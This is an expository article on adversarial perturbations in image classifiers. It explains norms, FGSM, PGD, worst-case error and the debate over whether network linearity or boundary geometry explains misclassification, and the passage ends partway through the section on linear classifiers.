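# Adversarial Perturbation Size and Misclassification in Neural Networks

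## What perturbation size means and three ways to ask whether it matters

An adversarial perturbation is a change that an attacker computes and applies to an input so that a neural network will misclassify it. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since 2013, mostly with image classifiers, where the change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known example, in which a perturbation changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image-recognition network, gave to a picture. The perturbation moved each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

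Published measurements do not always show that larger perturbations cause more misclassification. One might expect that if a faint pattern causes an error, a stronger version of it will too, and that an attacker allowed larger changes will succeed more often. Results sometimes differ from these expectations partly because of how networks behave, and partly because people measure different things and plot them all as accuracy against perturbation size.

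### Logits, margins and norms

A network receives an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a greyscale image or one per colour channel of each pixel for a colour image. The numbers usually range from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network uses them to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each possible class. A further function turns the logits into probabilities, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction.

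The margin compares the correct class with its nearest rival. If y is the correct class and f_k(x) is the logit of class k for the input x, then

m(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum over all classes k other than y.

The network classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive and misclassifies it when the margin is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero.

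Suppose a classifier with two classes receives a greyscale image of four pixels, x = (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 0.4). The logit of class A is the sum of pixels one and three, and the logit of class B is the sum of pixels two and four. The logits are 1.4 and 0.6, so the classifier picks A. If A is correct, the margin, which is A's logit minus B's, is 0.8. Adding the perturbation (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25) changes the image to (0.55, 0.45, 0.35, 0.65) and the logits to 0.9 and 1.1. The margin falls to −0.2, so the classifier picks B.

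A norm measures the size of a perturbation as a single number, and three norms are in common use. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 0.25. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes, here 0.5. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, here 1. The perturbation (−0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) would have led to the same logits, 0.9 and 1.1. Its L1 norm is also 1, but its L-infinity norm is twice as large, at 0.5, and its L2 norm is about 0.71.

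The gap between the norms widens with the number of pixels. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96. Authors often write sizes as fractions of 255 because image files store brightness in 255 steps.

The budget (ε) is the largest perturbation size an attack may use. Without a limit, the task would be trivial because an attacker could replace the input with a different picture. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) explains that budgets are kept small on the assumption that small perturbations don't change an input's true class. At a given budget, robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly after a particular attack. Worst-case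 error is the share of inputs for which some perturbation within the budget causes an error, whether or not any attack finds it. Worst-case accuracy is one minus worst-case error.

### How an attack arrives at its perturbation

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability, and its gradient records, for each pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear near the input, takes one step:

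x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

Every pixel changes by ε, the most an L-infinity limit allows, going up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) use the same reasoning to derive one-step attacks for other norms. Under an L2 limit, the step follows the gradient itself. Under an L1 limit, the attack changes only the pixel whose gradient is largest in magnitude, and changing one pixel made their network misclassify some of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset.

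Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed outside. The attack computes a fresh gradient after every step, and it usually starts from a random point within the budget. A later variant, APGD, sets the step size automatically.

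The extra steps make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples to make it resist them (adversarial training), then attacked it with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. The network and the budget were the same in all three attacks, so a robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is specified.

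Gradient-free attacks use only the network's outputs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes one such attack. Its L-infinity form starts by adding vertical stripes to the image, each randomly set to plus or minus ε. It then repeatedly picks a square patch at a random position, resets the changes there to plus or minus ε, and keeps the new image only if the margin has fallen. The patches shrink as the search continues, and it stops when the network misclassifies the image or the query limit is reached. Because the attack doesn't use gradients, it can succeed under gradient masking, where gradients are zero or misleading even though adversarial examples exist. Other gradient-free attacks work differently and vary in how much information they need from the network.

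### Three questions in one phrase

Someone who asks whether a larger perturbation reliably causes an error may mean any of three things.

- **Fixed direction:** if one perturbation already causes an error, does the label stay wrong when every component of it grows in proportion?
- **Worst case:** as the budget rises, does the share of inputs with at least one harmful perturbation inside the budget rise too?
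- **Attack success:** does a particular procedure, such as PGD, cause more errors when it runs with a larger budget?

A network with a single input pixel is enough to show that the three questions differ. Let p be the pixel's brightness, let the logit of the correct class be |p − 0.5|, and let the logit of the only other class be a constant 0.1. (Two rectified linear hidden units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute |p − 0.5|.) The margin is |p − 0.5| − 0.1, so the network errs when p is between 0.4 and 0.6 and is right everywhere else.

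At p = 0.2, the margin is 0.2. Brightening the pixel by 0.3 brings it to 0.5, where the margin is −0.1 and the network misclassifies the image. Brightening it by 0.5 instead brings it to 0.7, where the margin is +0.1 and the label is correct again. Scaling up a successful perturbation can therefore undo it, but the worst case has not improved, because an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can still choose a change of 0.3.

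### Why worst-case error cannot fall as the budget grows

Worst-case error cannot fall as the perturbation budget grows. For an input x, let B(x, ε) be the set of valid images whose distance from x, in some chosen norm, is at most ε. This set is called a ball, whatever its shape. If ε₁ is smaller than ε₂, every image within ε₁ of x is also within ε₂, so B(x, ε₁) lies inside B(x, ε₂). Any image in the smaller ball that the network gets wrong is therefore also in the larger ball, so every input that counts towards worst-case error at ε₁ also counts at ε₂. The error stays level if no further input becomes vulnerable between the two budgets.

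Worst-case error at budget ε is also the share of inputs whose shortest distance to an image the network gets wrong is no more than ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, define what they call a robustness curve this way. The curve is a cumulative distribution, so it never decreases as ε grows.

The proof doesn't depend on any property of the network, so it holds for a linear classifier, a deep network with a highly irregular decision boundary, and a network with random weights. A rise in worst-case error is therefore not evidence for the linearity assumption, the claim that a network's logits change almost linearly between an input and its adversarial example. Even if a network violated this assumption everywhere, its worst-case error would still rise or stay level as perturbation size increased.

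The same reasoning applies across norms. A perturbation's L-infinity norm is at most its L2 norm, which is at most its L1 norm. At the same numerical budget, the L1 ball therefore sits inside the L2 ball, which sits inside the L-infinity ball. For example, a budget of 0.5 is modest in L2 but very large in L-infinity. Worst-case error at a given budget is therefore at least as high under L-infinity as under L2, and at least as high under L2 as under L1.

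The proof does not rank one network against another. Risse and colleagues used PGD to estimate errors for several CIFAR-10 networks. At an L-infinity budget of 1/255, the error was 38% for a network with adversarial training and 43% for one trained with a different robust loss. At 8/255, the figures were 92% and 73%. Each network's error rose with the budget, but their order reversed. Such reversals are common. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places in a ranking when the L2 budget changed from the standard benchmark value.

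### What an accuracy curve from FGSM or PGD measures

The fixed-direction question does not involve nested sets. It compares x plus the perturbation with another image further along the same line, and the network's output at one does not constrain its output at the other. Attack success can also fall as the budget grows. A larger ball contains every image in the smaller one, but the attack returns only one image, which may not be the one that worked before. Worst-case error, which cannot fall as the budget grows, is an upper bound on the success rate of any attack.

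For FGSM, the fixed-direction and attack-success questions are equivalent. The method computes the sign of the gradient once, at the unaltered input, and ε only scales it, so running FGSM at ten budgets tests ten points on one straight line. Goodfellow and colleagues recorded the logits of all ten digits along such a line for one handwritten 4, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. In the one-pixel network, however, FGSM brightens the pixel and succeeds at ε = 0.3 but fails at ε = 0.5.

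Clipping complicates this slightly. Valid pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so evaluators usually clip perturbed images to that range, as *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026) does for FGSM at budgets from 0.05 to 0.35. If the attack increases a pixel that starts at 0.9, that pixel stops changing after 0.1 while others continue, so the path bends at that point. If an image contains only pure black and white pixels, the path stays straight up to ε = 1, because each pixel either cannot move at all or can move across the full range.

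An FGSM curve also hides changes in individual images because it reports accuracy over a whole test set. If ten images become errors between two budgets and three others return to the correct label, the curve shows only a net increase of seven errors. A steadily falling curve could therefore include many images that behave like the single pixel above. Answering the fixed-direction question requires following each image separately.

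A PGD curve measures only attack success. Changing the budget changes the random starting point and when the projection Π takes effect, so later gradients are computed at different points. The final perturbation at 16/255 need not resemble the one at 8/255, and PGD can even fail at a larger budget after succeeding at a smaller one. This happens on the one-pixel network when PGD takes two steps of size ε/2 without a random start and only the final image is checked. At ε = 0.3, the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.35 to 0.5, which the network misclassifies. At ε = 0.5, it goes from 0.2 to 0.45 to 0.7. The image at 0.45 is adversarial, but the network classifies the final image correctly. Smaller steps, or keeping the best image found so far, would have prevented this failure.

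Step settings matter on real images too. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so the steps could change a pixel by up to 0.4, more than the budget. If an evaluator raised the budget to 0.8 but kept the same steps, an attack starting from the original image could never reach the new limit. Carlini and colleagues advise increasing the number of steps roughly in proportion to the budget. They also expect success to increase with the budget, and treat any decrease as one of several signs that an attack is probably flawed.

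PGD works at a fixed budget, so each point on the curve needs a separate run. A minimum-norm attack instead searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error on each input, and the evaluator then counts, for each ε, how many inputs needed more than ε. Scionis and colleagues build their curves this way. Such a curve never rises as ε grows, even if the attack is poor, because an input defeated at one size counts as defeated at every larger size. However, a poor attack places the whole curve too high, since the distance it finds can exceed the true shortest distance but can never be less.

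A smooth decline in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an attack is close to the worst case. In two PGD results on defended networks, accuracy falls at every step but at very different rates. In *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), twenty-step PGD left accuracies of 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at L-infinity budgets of 8, 16, 32 and 64/255. In *DRIFT* (2025), accuracy fell more gradually, from 76.13% at 2/255 to 58.62% at 20/255. The networks and training methods differ, so these numbers don't show which defence is better. But the attack in the *DRIFT* experiment took no account of the defence, and the paper describes the figures as an upper bound on robustness. Only tests with stronger attacks could show how much of the 58.62% would remain.

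### Budgets that reach every image

Worst-case accuracy is known in advance when the budget is large enough to turn any valid image into any other. Two valid images can differ by at most 1 in any pixel, so an L-infinity budget of 1 is enough. For an image of d numbers, the corresponding L2 budget is √d, about 55 for CIFAR-10, and the L1 budget is d. An input is then safe only if the network assigns that input's correct label to every valid image. Any network that gives different labels to some valid images therefore has zero worst-case accuracy. A network that always gives the same label keeps its ordinary accuracy.

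Once a perturbation is large enough to change what an image shows, "error" loses most of its ordinary meaning. Worst-case error holds the original label fixed, so if an attacker redraws a cat as a truck, the network is counted as wrong for classifying it as a truck. Carlini and colleagues accept this consequence and hold that an attack with no limit on perturbation size should reach 100% success, even if it does so by turning the input into a real member of another class. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses the same expectation to identify attacks that are not working properly.

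Half that L-infinity budget, ε = 0.5, is enough to defeat classification. Every pixel value between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of 0.5, so an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey rectangle. The network must give the rectangle some label, and that label is right for the images of at most one class. With ten equally common classes, worst-case accuracy therefore cannot exceed 10%, the same as random guessing.

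This bound rules out at least one published result as a measure of worst-case accuracy. Shaham and colleagues measured accuracy against ε using only FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues point out that the reported accuracy was 70% at ε = 0.7. That figure may still be correct for FGSM, which cannot produce the grey rectangle even though ε allows it. FGSM shifts every pixel by the same amount before clipping, in a direction taken from the gradient, whereas turning an image grey requires shifting each pixel by an amount that depends on its distance from 0.5.

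Errors can become unavoidable well before 0.5. If two images of different classes are D apart, the image halfway between them is within D/2 of both, and any label the network gives it is wrong for at least one of the pair. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured these distances in the L-infinity norm. The closest pair of differently labelled training images was 0.212 apart in CIFAR-10 and 0.737 apart in MNIST, so errors become unavoidable at about 0.106 (27/255) and 0.37 respectively. They also proved that if classes are separated by at least D, some classifier is accurate and makes no errors for any perturbation up to D/2. The customary CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is less than a third of that limit, so when a network fails on these images at 8/255, the cause must be the network and how it was trained, not the distance between the classes.

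## The view that networks are fooled because they are too linear

One early explanation for why small perturbations fool networks is that networks respond to their inputs too much like linear functions, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight and add up the results. After adversarial examples were discovered, some researchers instead suspected extreme nonlinearity combined with overfitting, which might cause errors in tiny pockets scattered among correctly classified images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that neither nonlinearity nor overfitting was necessary, because a plain linear classifier with enough inputs is also vulnerable.

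### How small changes add up

Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x, where w is its list of weights and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If an attacker adds a perturbation η to the image x, the score becomes

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η.

The perturbation changes the score by w·η, whatever the image shows. Under an L-infinity budget, each entry of η can be at most ε in magnitude, so entry i can change the score by at most ε|w_i|. It raises the score by that amount when it has the same sign as w_i. Choosing every entry this way gives η = ε · sign(w), and the score rises by

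w·η = ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = εmn,

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average magnitude of the weights. Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same amount.

The L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel but lets every pixel change. A colour image 224 pixels on a side, a common size for ImageNet photographs, has n = 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is m = 0.001 and ε is 1/255, the score changes by about 0.59. Each number contributes about four millionths on average, but all the contributions have the same sign.

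Random noise of the same size has far less effect. If each number goes up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions to the score cancel. When every weight has magnitude 0.001, the score typically changes by about 0.0015, which is √n, or 388, times smaller than the attacker's 0.59. A linear classifier that looks very stable under noise can therefore still fail under attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that because an 8-bit image file discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, changes below that level should not affect a classifier's output. They still affect a linear classifier, because it applies the same weight to a change of any size.

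The effect εmn grows in proportion to the number of inputs n only if the average weight m stays the same. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that m usually shrinks as n grows. Engineers normally give a network starting weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, which keeps signals at a steady size from layer to layer. This makes m shrink like 1/√n, so εmn grows like √n. An image 224 pixels on a side has 49 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image, so the predicted increase is 7-fold rather than 49-fold. Tanay and Griffin had raised a related objection in 2016, that the ordinary score w·x can also grow with n.

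### Deriving FGSM and the distance to the boundary

A neural network is not a linear function, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that it is close enough to one for the same attack to work. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. A rectified linear unit, for example, is exactly linear whenever its input is positive. If the loss L is roughly linear near an image, then

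L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·η.

With the gradient in place of w, the same reasoning gives the FGSM step, η = ε · sign(∇L(x)). The predicted increase in loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. The loss depends on the image only through a single linear score, so no other perturbation within the budget can raise the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

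The same calculation also gives the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Let g be the gap between the logit of the correct class and that of one rival, and let v be the difference between their weight vectors. A perturbation with an L-infinity norm of ε can reduce the gap by at most ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the L1 norm of v. The distance to the boundary between the two classes is therefore g/‖v‖₁. The norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the perturbation. L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals, and L2 is its own dual.

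In the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, the gap is 0.8 and the weight difference is (1, −1, 1, −1), whose L1, L2 and L-infinity norms are 4, 2 and 1. Dividing the gap by these norms gives the distance to the boundary, which is 0.2 in L-infinity, 0.4 in L2 and 0.8 in L1. The perturbation of 0.25 per pixel caused an error because it exceeds the L-infinity distance of 0.2.

With several rival classes, the distance is the smallest of these ratios. The nearest boundary need not belong to the class with the second-highest logit, because a class further behind may have a larger weight difference. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this calculation into an attack. It replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. On a linear classifier, it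 would finish in one step.

### What full linearity predicts

With a fully linear classifier, once a perturbation causes an error, scaling it up in the same direction keeps the label wrong. For each other class, the images on which the correct class scores higher lie on one side of a flat boundary. The region assigned to the correct class is where all these sides overlap. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe it as a convex polyhedron, a flat-sided shape that contains the straight segment between any two of its points.

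A straight path that starts at a correctly classified image and leaves this region can never come back. If it did, the starting image and the later one would both lie in the region, but part of the segment between them would not, which is impossible because the region is convex. The network may switch from one wrong label to another along the way, but it cannot return to the correct one.

Along a straight line, the gap to each rival class changes at a constant rate. The margin is the smallest of these gaps, so its slope can decrease when a different rival becomes the closest, but it can never increase. If a perturbation lowers the margin from 0.8 to −0.2, doubling the perturbation therefore lowers the margin to −1.2 or below. In the four-pixel classifier, which has only one rival class, the result is exactly −1.2.

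Clipping can break this guarantee, because a pixel that lowers the margin may reach 0 or 1 and stop changing while another pixel that raises the margin keeps changing. The guarantee still holds with two classes and an FGSM perturbation, because every pixel change then lowers the margin and clipping can only slow the decrease.

Linearity also predicts that FGSM will always work if ε is large enough and the image isn't clipped. With the usual loss, the gradient is a weighted average of each rival class's weight vector minus the correct class's. A step along the gradient's sign must therefore raise at least one rival's logit relative to the correct one. In a linear model it does so at a constant rate, so that rival eventually overtakes the correct class. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that on some datasets FGSM failed on part of the data even at very large ε. Clipping might explain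 some of these failures, but the rest would require the network to respond nonlinearly to the perturbation.

A third prediction is that repeated steps do not help. In a two-class linear classifier, the sign of the gradient is the same everywhere, so PGD can do no better than FGSM. The same perturbation also fools the classifier on every image of a class whose distance to the boundary is less than ε.

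### The evidence from 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM against several kinds of classifier. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for more than two classes. A maxout network has hidden units that each output the largest of several linear functions. A radial basis function (RBF) network is much less linear, because its units respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored centre. Confidence here means the average probability that the classifier gives to its wrong answers.

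| Classifier | Images | ε | Error after FGSM | Confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Preprocessing changed the pixel range of the CIFAR-10 images, so their ε is not on the same scale as the others. For MNIST, an ε of 0.25 is below 0.37, the value at which errors become unavoidable on the closest pair of training images, so these failures come from the classifiers and not from overlapping classes.

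The results fit the linear explanation. A single step, which is derived from a linear approximation and takes little computation, fooled deep networks almost as often as it fooled a linear classifier. The RBF network made fewer errors and assigned very low confidence to its mistakes, but it differs from the other models in more than linearity. Shallow RBF networks generalise poorly, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models with enough nonlinearity to resist the attack, the models had high error even on their training data.

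A high error rate at a single ε is also an indirect measure of linearity. FGSM succeeds whenever a step of size ε along the sign of the gradient causes an error, even if the logits curve a great deal along the way. The same problem affects *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which studies "unlearnable" data, training images altered so that networks learn little of use from them. Training on a mixture of clean and altered images made networks much more vulnerable to FGSM. The paper interprets this as a sign that they had become more linear, but smaller margins or steeper gradients would also have raised the error rate.

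The plot of a maxout network's logits for a handwritten 4 is more direct evidence. The logits followed lines with few visible bends, and those of the wrong classes rose further above the correct class's logit as ε grew. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that errors occupy broad, continuous regions, and that adversarial examples occur for almost any sufficiently large ε if the direction is right.

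The plot supports this for one image and one network. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so its logits follow straight segments along any line. The important features are how often the slope changes and by how much. The one-pixel network in the previous section was also piecewise linear, and its single bend was enough to restore the correct label at a larger perturbation.

The linear explanation can also explain why different classifiers make the same mistakes. If they all learn roughly the same weights from the same task, one perturbation should push them all towards the same wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues created adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and tested them on softmax regression and an RBF network. When both the maxout network and the other classifier were wrong, softmax regression predicted the same wrong digit as the maxout network 84.6% of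 the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time. Two classifiers choosing at random among nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so even the RBF network agreed with the maxout network far more often than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the RBF network also has a strong linear component.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that the weakness can be corrected. A linear classifier cannot keep its output nearly constant around each training image and still give different images different labels, but a network with a hidden layer can if it is trained to do so. Training a maxout network on FGSM examples reduced its error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, with errors of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. This difference follows from the linear argument, because the effects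 of random changes mostly cancel.

### Predicting the smallest harmful perturbation

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear approximation numerically. They used an L2 version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε along the gradient itself:

x′ = x + ε · ∇L/‖∇L‖₂.

For each class k, let Γ_k be the rate at which its logit changes as the image starts to move in this direction. If the network were linear, the logit would become f_k(x) + εΓ_k. A rival class k would then catch up with the top class, here numbered 1, when

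ε = (f₁(x) − f_k(x)) / (Γ_k − Γ₁).

The numerator is the gap, and the denominator is the rate at which the gap closes. The smallest positive ratio over all rival classes is the predicted perturbation size at which the label changes.

Cubuk and colleagues compared this prediction with the actual smallest ε for every image in the MNIST test set. The predicted and actual values agreed closely when the actual value was small, and differed more as it grew. For one example they followed in detail, the tangent lines also gave a good estimate of where the two leading logits crossed.

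The calculation also predicts how the error rate grows with ε. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50/255, the network switched to the class it had originally ranked second. If the gap between the top two logits shrinks at a similar rate on all images as ε grows, the error rate at ε is roughly the share of images whose original gap is smaller than some constant times ε. Cubuk and colleagues showed that if logits behaved like independent random numbers, small gaps of different sizes would be about equally common. Doubling a small ε would then fool twice as many images.

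The measured error rates came close to this. Error grew as a power of ε, with an exponent between 0.9 and 1.3 for FGSM, its L2 version and PGD. With an exponent of 1, doubling ε doubles the error, and with an exponent of 1.3, it multiplies the error by about 2.5. The pattern held for linear classifiers, small convolutional networks, large ImageNet networks, and even a network that had memorised randomly shuffled MNIST labels. The exponent was higher, ranging from about 1.8 to 2.5, for a single-step attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely.

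This growth law holds only for small perturbations. For the ImageNet networks, Cubuk and colleagues observed it below 0.2/255, a change too small for an image file to store. At that size, the attack already caused between 10% and 25% more errors than on clean images. For a 32-layer CIFAR-10 network, the law held up to 1/255. At larger sizes, the error levelled off. Some levelling is inevitable because an error rate cannot exceed 100%, but Cubuk and colleagues suspected that a different mechanism operated at these sizes. In their tests, training on one-step adversarial examples protected ImageNet networks against perturbations between 0.2/255 and 32/255 but made little difference below 0.2/255.

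Close agreement at small ε only modestly supports the linearity assumption. Any smooth function is approximately linear over a short enough distance, and a tiny perturbation moves an image only a short distance. The growth law would therefore also appear in a strongly curved network if enough images had small gaps.

Cubuk and colleagues also disagree with Goodfellow and colleagues about the cause of adversarial examples. They attribute them mainly to the large number of images on which the top two logits are close together, and not to depth or the number of inputs. But by their own formula, the gap between the logits cannot explain adversarial examples alone, because the distance to the boundary also depends on how fast a perturbation closes the gap. If every logit became ten times larger, the gaps and the rates at which they close would both grow tenfold, and the distance would stay the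 same.

They tested their explanation by adding to the training loss a term that rewards confident predictions. The gaps widened and the networks resisted direct attacks better, but they did not significantly improve against attacks made without access to the network. Widening the gaps may therefore have made the gradients less useful to an attacker without moving the boundary much further away.

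### Tests from 2026

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more inputs make a network easier to fool. The researchers shrank the same photographs to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels on a side, and trained separate networks at each size. The largest images had about 39 times as many input values as the smallest. The researchers used many small gradient steps to search for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network on each image, and recorded the mean squared change per input value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

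For a linear classifier, the L2 distance to the boundary is the gap between the logits divided by the L2 norm of the weight difference. That norm grows like m√n, where m is the average weight size and n is the number of input values. If the gap and m both stayed fixed as images grew, the mean squared change needed to reach the boundary would fall like 1/n², or about 1,500-fold in this experiment. If the gap stayed fixed but m shrank like 1/√n, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue, it would fall like 1/n, or 39-fold.

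For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell by a factor of between about 6 and just over 20, depending on the dataset. For three undefended convolutional networks, it fell by a factor of about 8 to 130 on two of the datasets, one of food photographs and one of AI-generated images. These figures are compatible with the corrected forecast and far below the original one, but they vary too much to confirm an exact rate. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues do not settle the cause, which might be the networks' design or how high-dimensional geometry interacts with the data.

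A similar pattern appears outside image recognition. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) examines networks that use traffic measurements to detect intrusions into computer systems. Gradient attacks succeeded far more often with 123 measurements than with 12, although in several configurations the success rate first fell as the number rose to 30. Each added measurement also gives the detector new information, so this test isolates the effect of the number of inputs less well than resizing an image does.

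The prediction about repeated steps has held up less well. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that the linear theory struggles to explain why PGD beats FGSM, and infers that local nonlinearity matters. The objection has some force, since PGD cannot beat FGSM on a two-class linear classifier. With more classes, however, even a linear classifier's loss gradient changes direction as the probabilities change, so extra steps can help a little. Mądry and colleagues also measured the gap between FGSM and PGD on CIFAR-10 in a network with adversarial training, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues made their original claim about ordinary networks.

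Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, checked the linear forecast more directly, using the first step of DeepFool. That step goes to the nearest boundary of the linear approximation and then 2% further, so it would always change a linear classifier's label. Across four ImageNet classifiers, it changed the label for only 8.5% to 39.4% of images.

The prediction was more accurate than that success rate suggests. On a typical image, the gap between the logits changed by 66% to 94% of the predicted amount, depending on the classifier. Because the step overshoots by only 2%, even a shortfall of a few per cent leaves the label unchanged. One to four steps were typically enough to change the label. The gradient at the original image thus gave a useful direction but underestimated how far the image had to move.

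These first steps typically had a root-mean-square change of only 0.06 to 0.13 of a pixel step (1/255). The example with 150,528 inputs used a full pixel step, and at about that size the linear prediction can be far off. Szymkowiak and colleagues perturbed images in the direction of greatest predicted change and measured how far they moved in the internal feature space of seven trained networks. At 1.17 pixel steps, the features typically moved between 2% and 18% of the predicted distance. The study used a different direction from FGSM and measured features rather than logits, but it still shows that a sum like εmn, with a modern network's gradient in place of the weights, can greatly overstate the effect of changing every pixel by 1/255.

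## The view that data and boundary geometry matter more than linearity

Rival explanations attribute adversarial examples to where the decision boundary lies relative to the data. Their supporters argue that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient, because small perturbations also fool strongly nonlinear classifiers and some linear classifiers resist every small perturbation. If they are right, an error need not persist as a perturbation grows, since a larger perturbation can move the image back across a curved boundary to the correct side.

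### Errors in rare pockets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues suggested in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that adversarial examples lie in pockets so rare that they almost never appear in a test set, yet so widely scattered that nearly every image has one close by. They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which a random draw from a continuous range will almost certainly miss, even though there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to whatever number is drawn.

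Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this analogy into a classifier that separates positive from negative numbers. It labels irrational numbers correctly and rational numbers wrongly, so its error on random numbers is zero. If the input is √2, a perturbation of 1.4 − √2 (about −0.0142) moves it to 1.4, which is rational and therefore misclassified. Doubling the perturbation moves the input to 2.8 − √2, which is irrational and classified correctly. Worst-case error is 100% at every perturbation budget above zero, yet almost any change to the size of a successful perturbation restores the correct label.

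Real networks behave differently. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged successful perturbations by about 40%, the original network still misclassified every example, and other networks misclassified more of them than before. Goodfellow and colleagues also found wrong labels over a continuous range of perturbation sizes along the FGSM direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues raised two further objections. First, different networks often give an adversarial example the same wrong label, which would be surprising if each network had its own scattered pockets. Second, when they attacked an average of twelve maxout networks at ε = 0.25, it misclassified 91.1% of the digits, although averaging should remove most errors that are specific to individual networks. Perturbations designed against only one of the twelve still gave the average an error rate of 87.9%.

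Adversarial examples can also be probable inputs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites an experiment with data on two concentric spheres, in which an attack confined to the spheres still found misclassified points.

These results are evidence against isolated points and very thin pockets, but larger pockets remain possible. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, found such pockets in support vector machines (SVMs), which are classifiers trained to leave a wide gap between two classes. With radial basis functions, the SVM often assigned small pockets to one class and everything else to the other. The SVM then misclassifies an image of the second class only inside a pocket, and a perturbation that keeps growing in one direction will eventually move the image out of that pocket,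 if the pixel limits allow.

### Larger images and a linear classifier that resists attack

Tanay and Griffin dispute the claim that having more inputs makes a linear classifier easier to fool. They argue that if the mix of pixel values and weights stays the same as images get larger, the classifier's score on an unaltered image grows as fast as the change an attacker can cause in that score.

They trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first on 28×28-pixel images and then on versions enlarged to 200×200, which have 51 times as many inputs. They created the extra pixels by interpolation and added a little random noise to both sets. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. These correspond to root-mean-square changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so the larger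 images were barely easier to attack.

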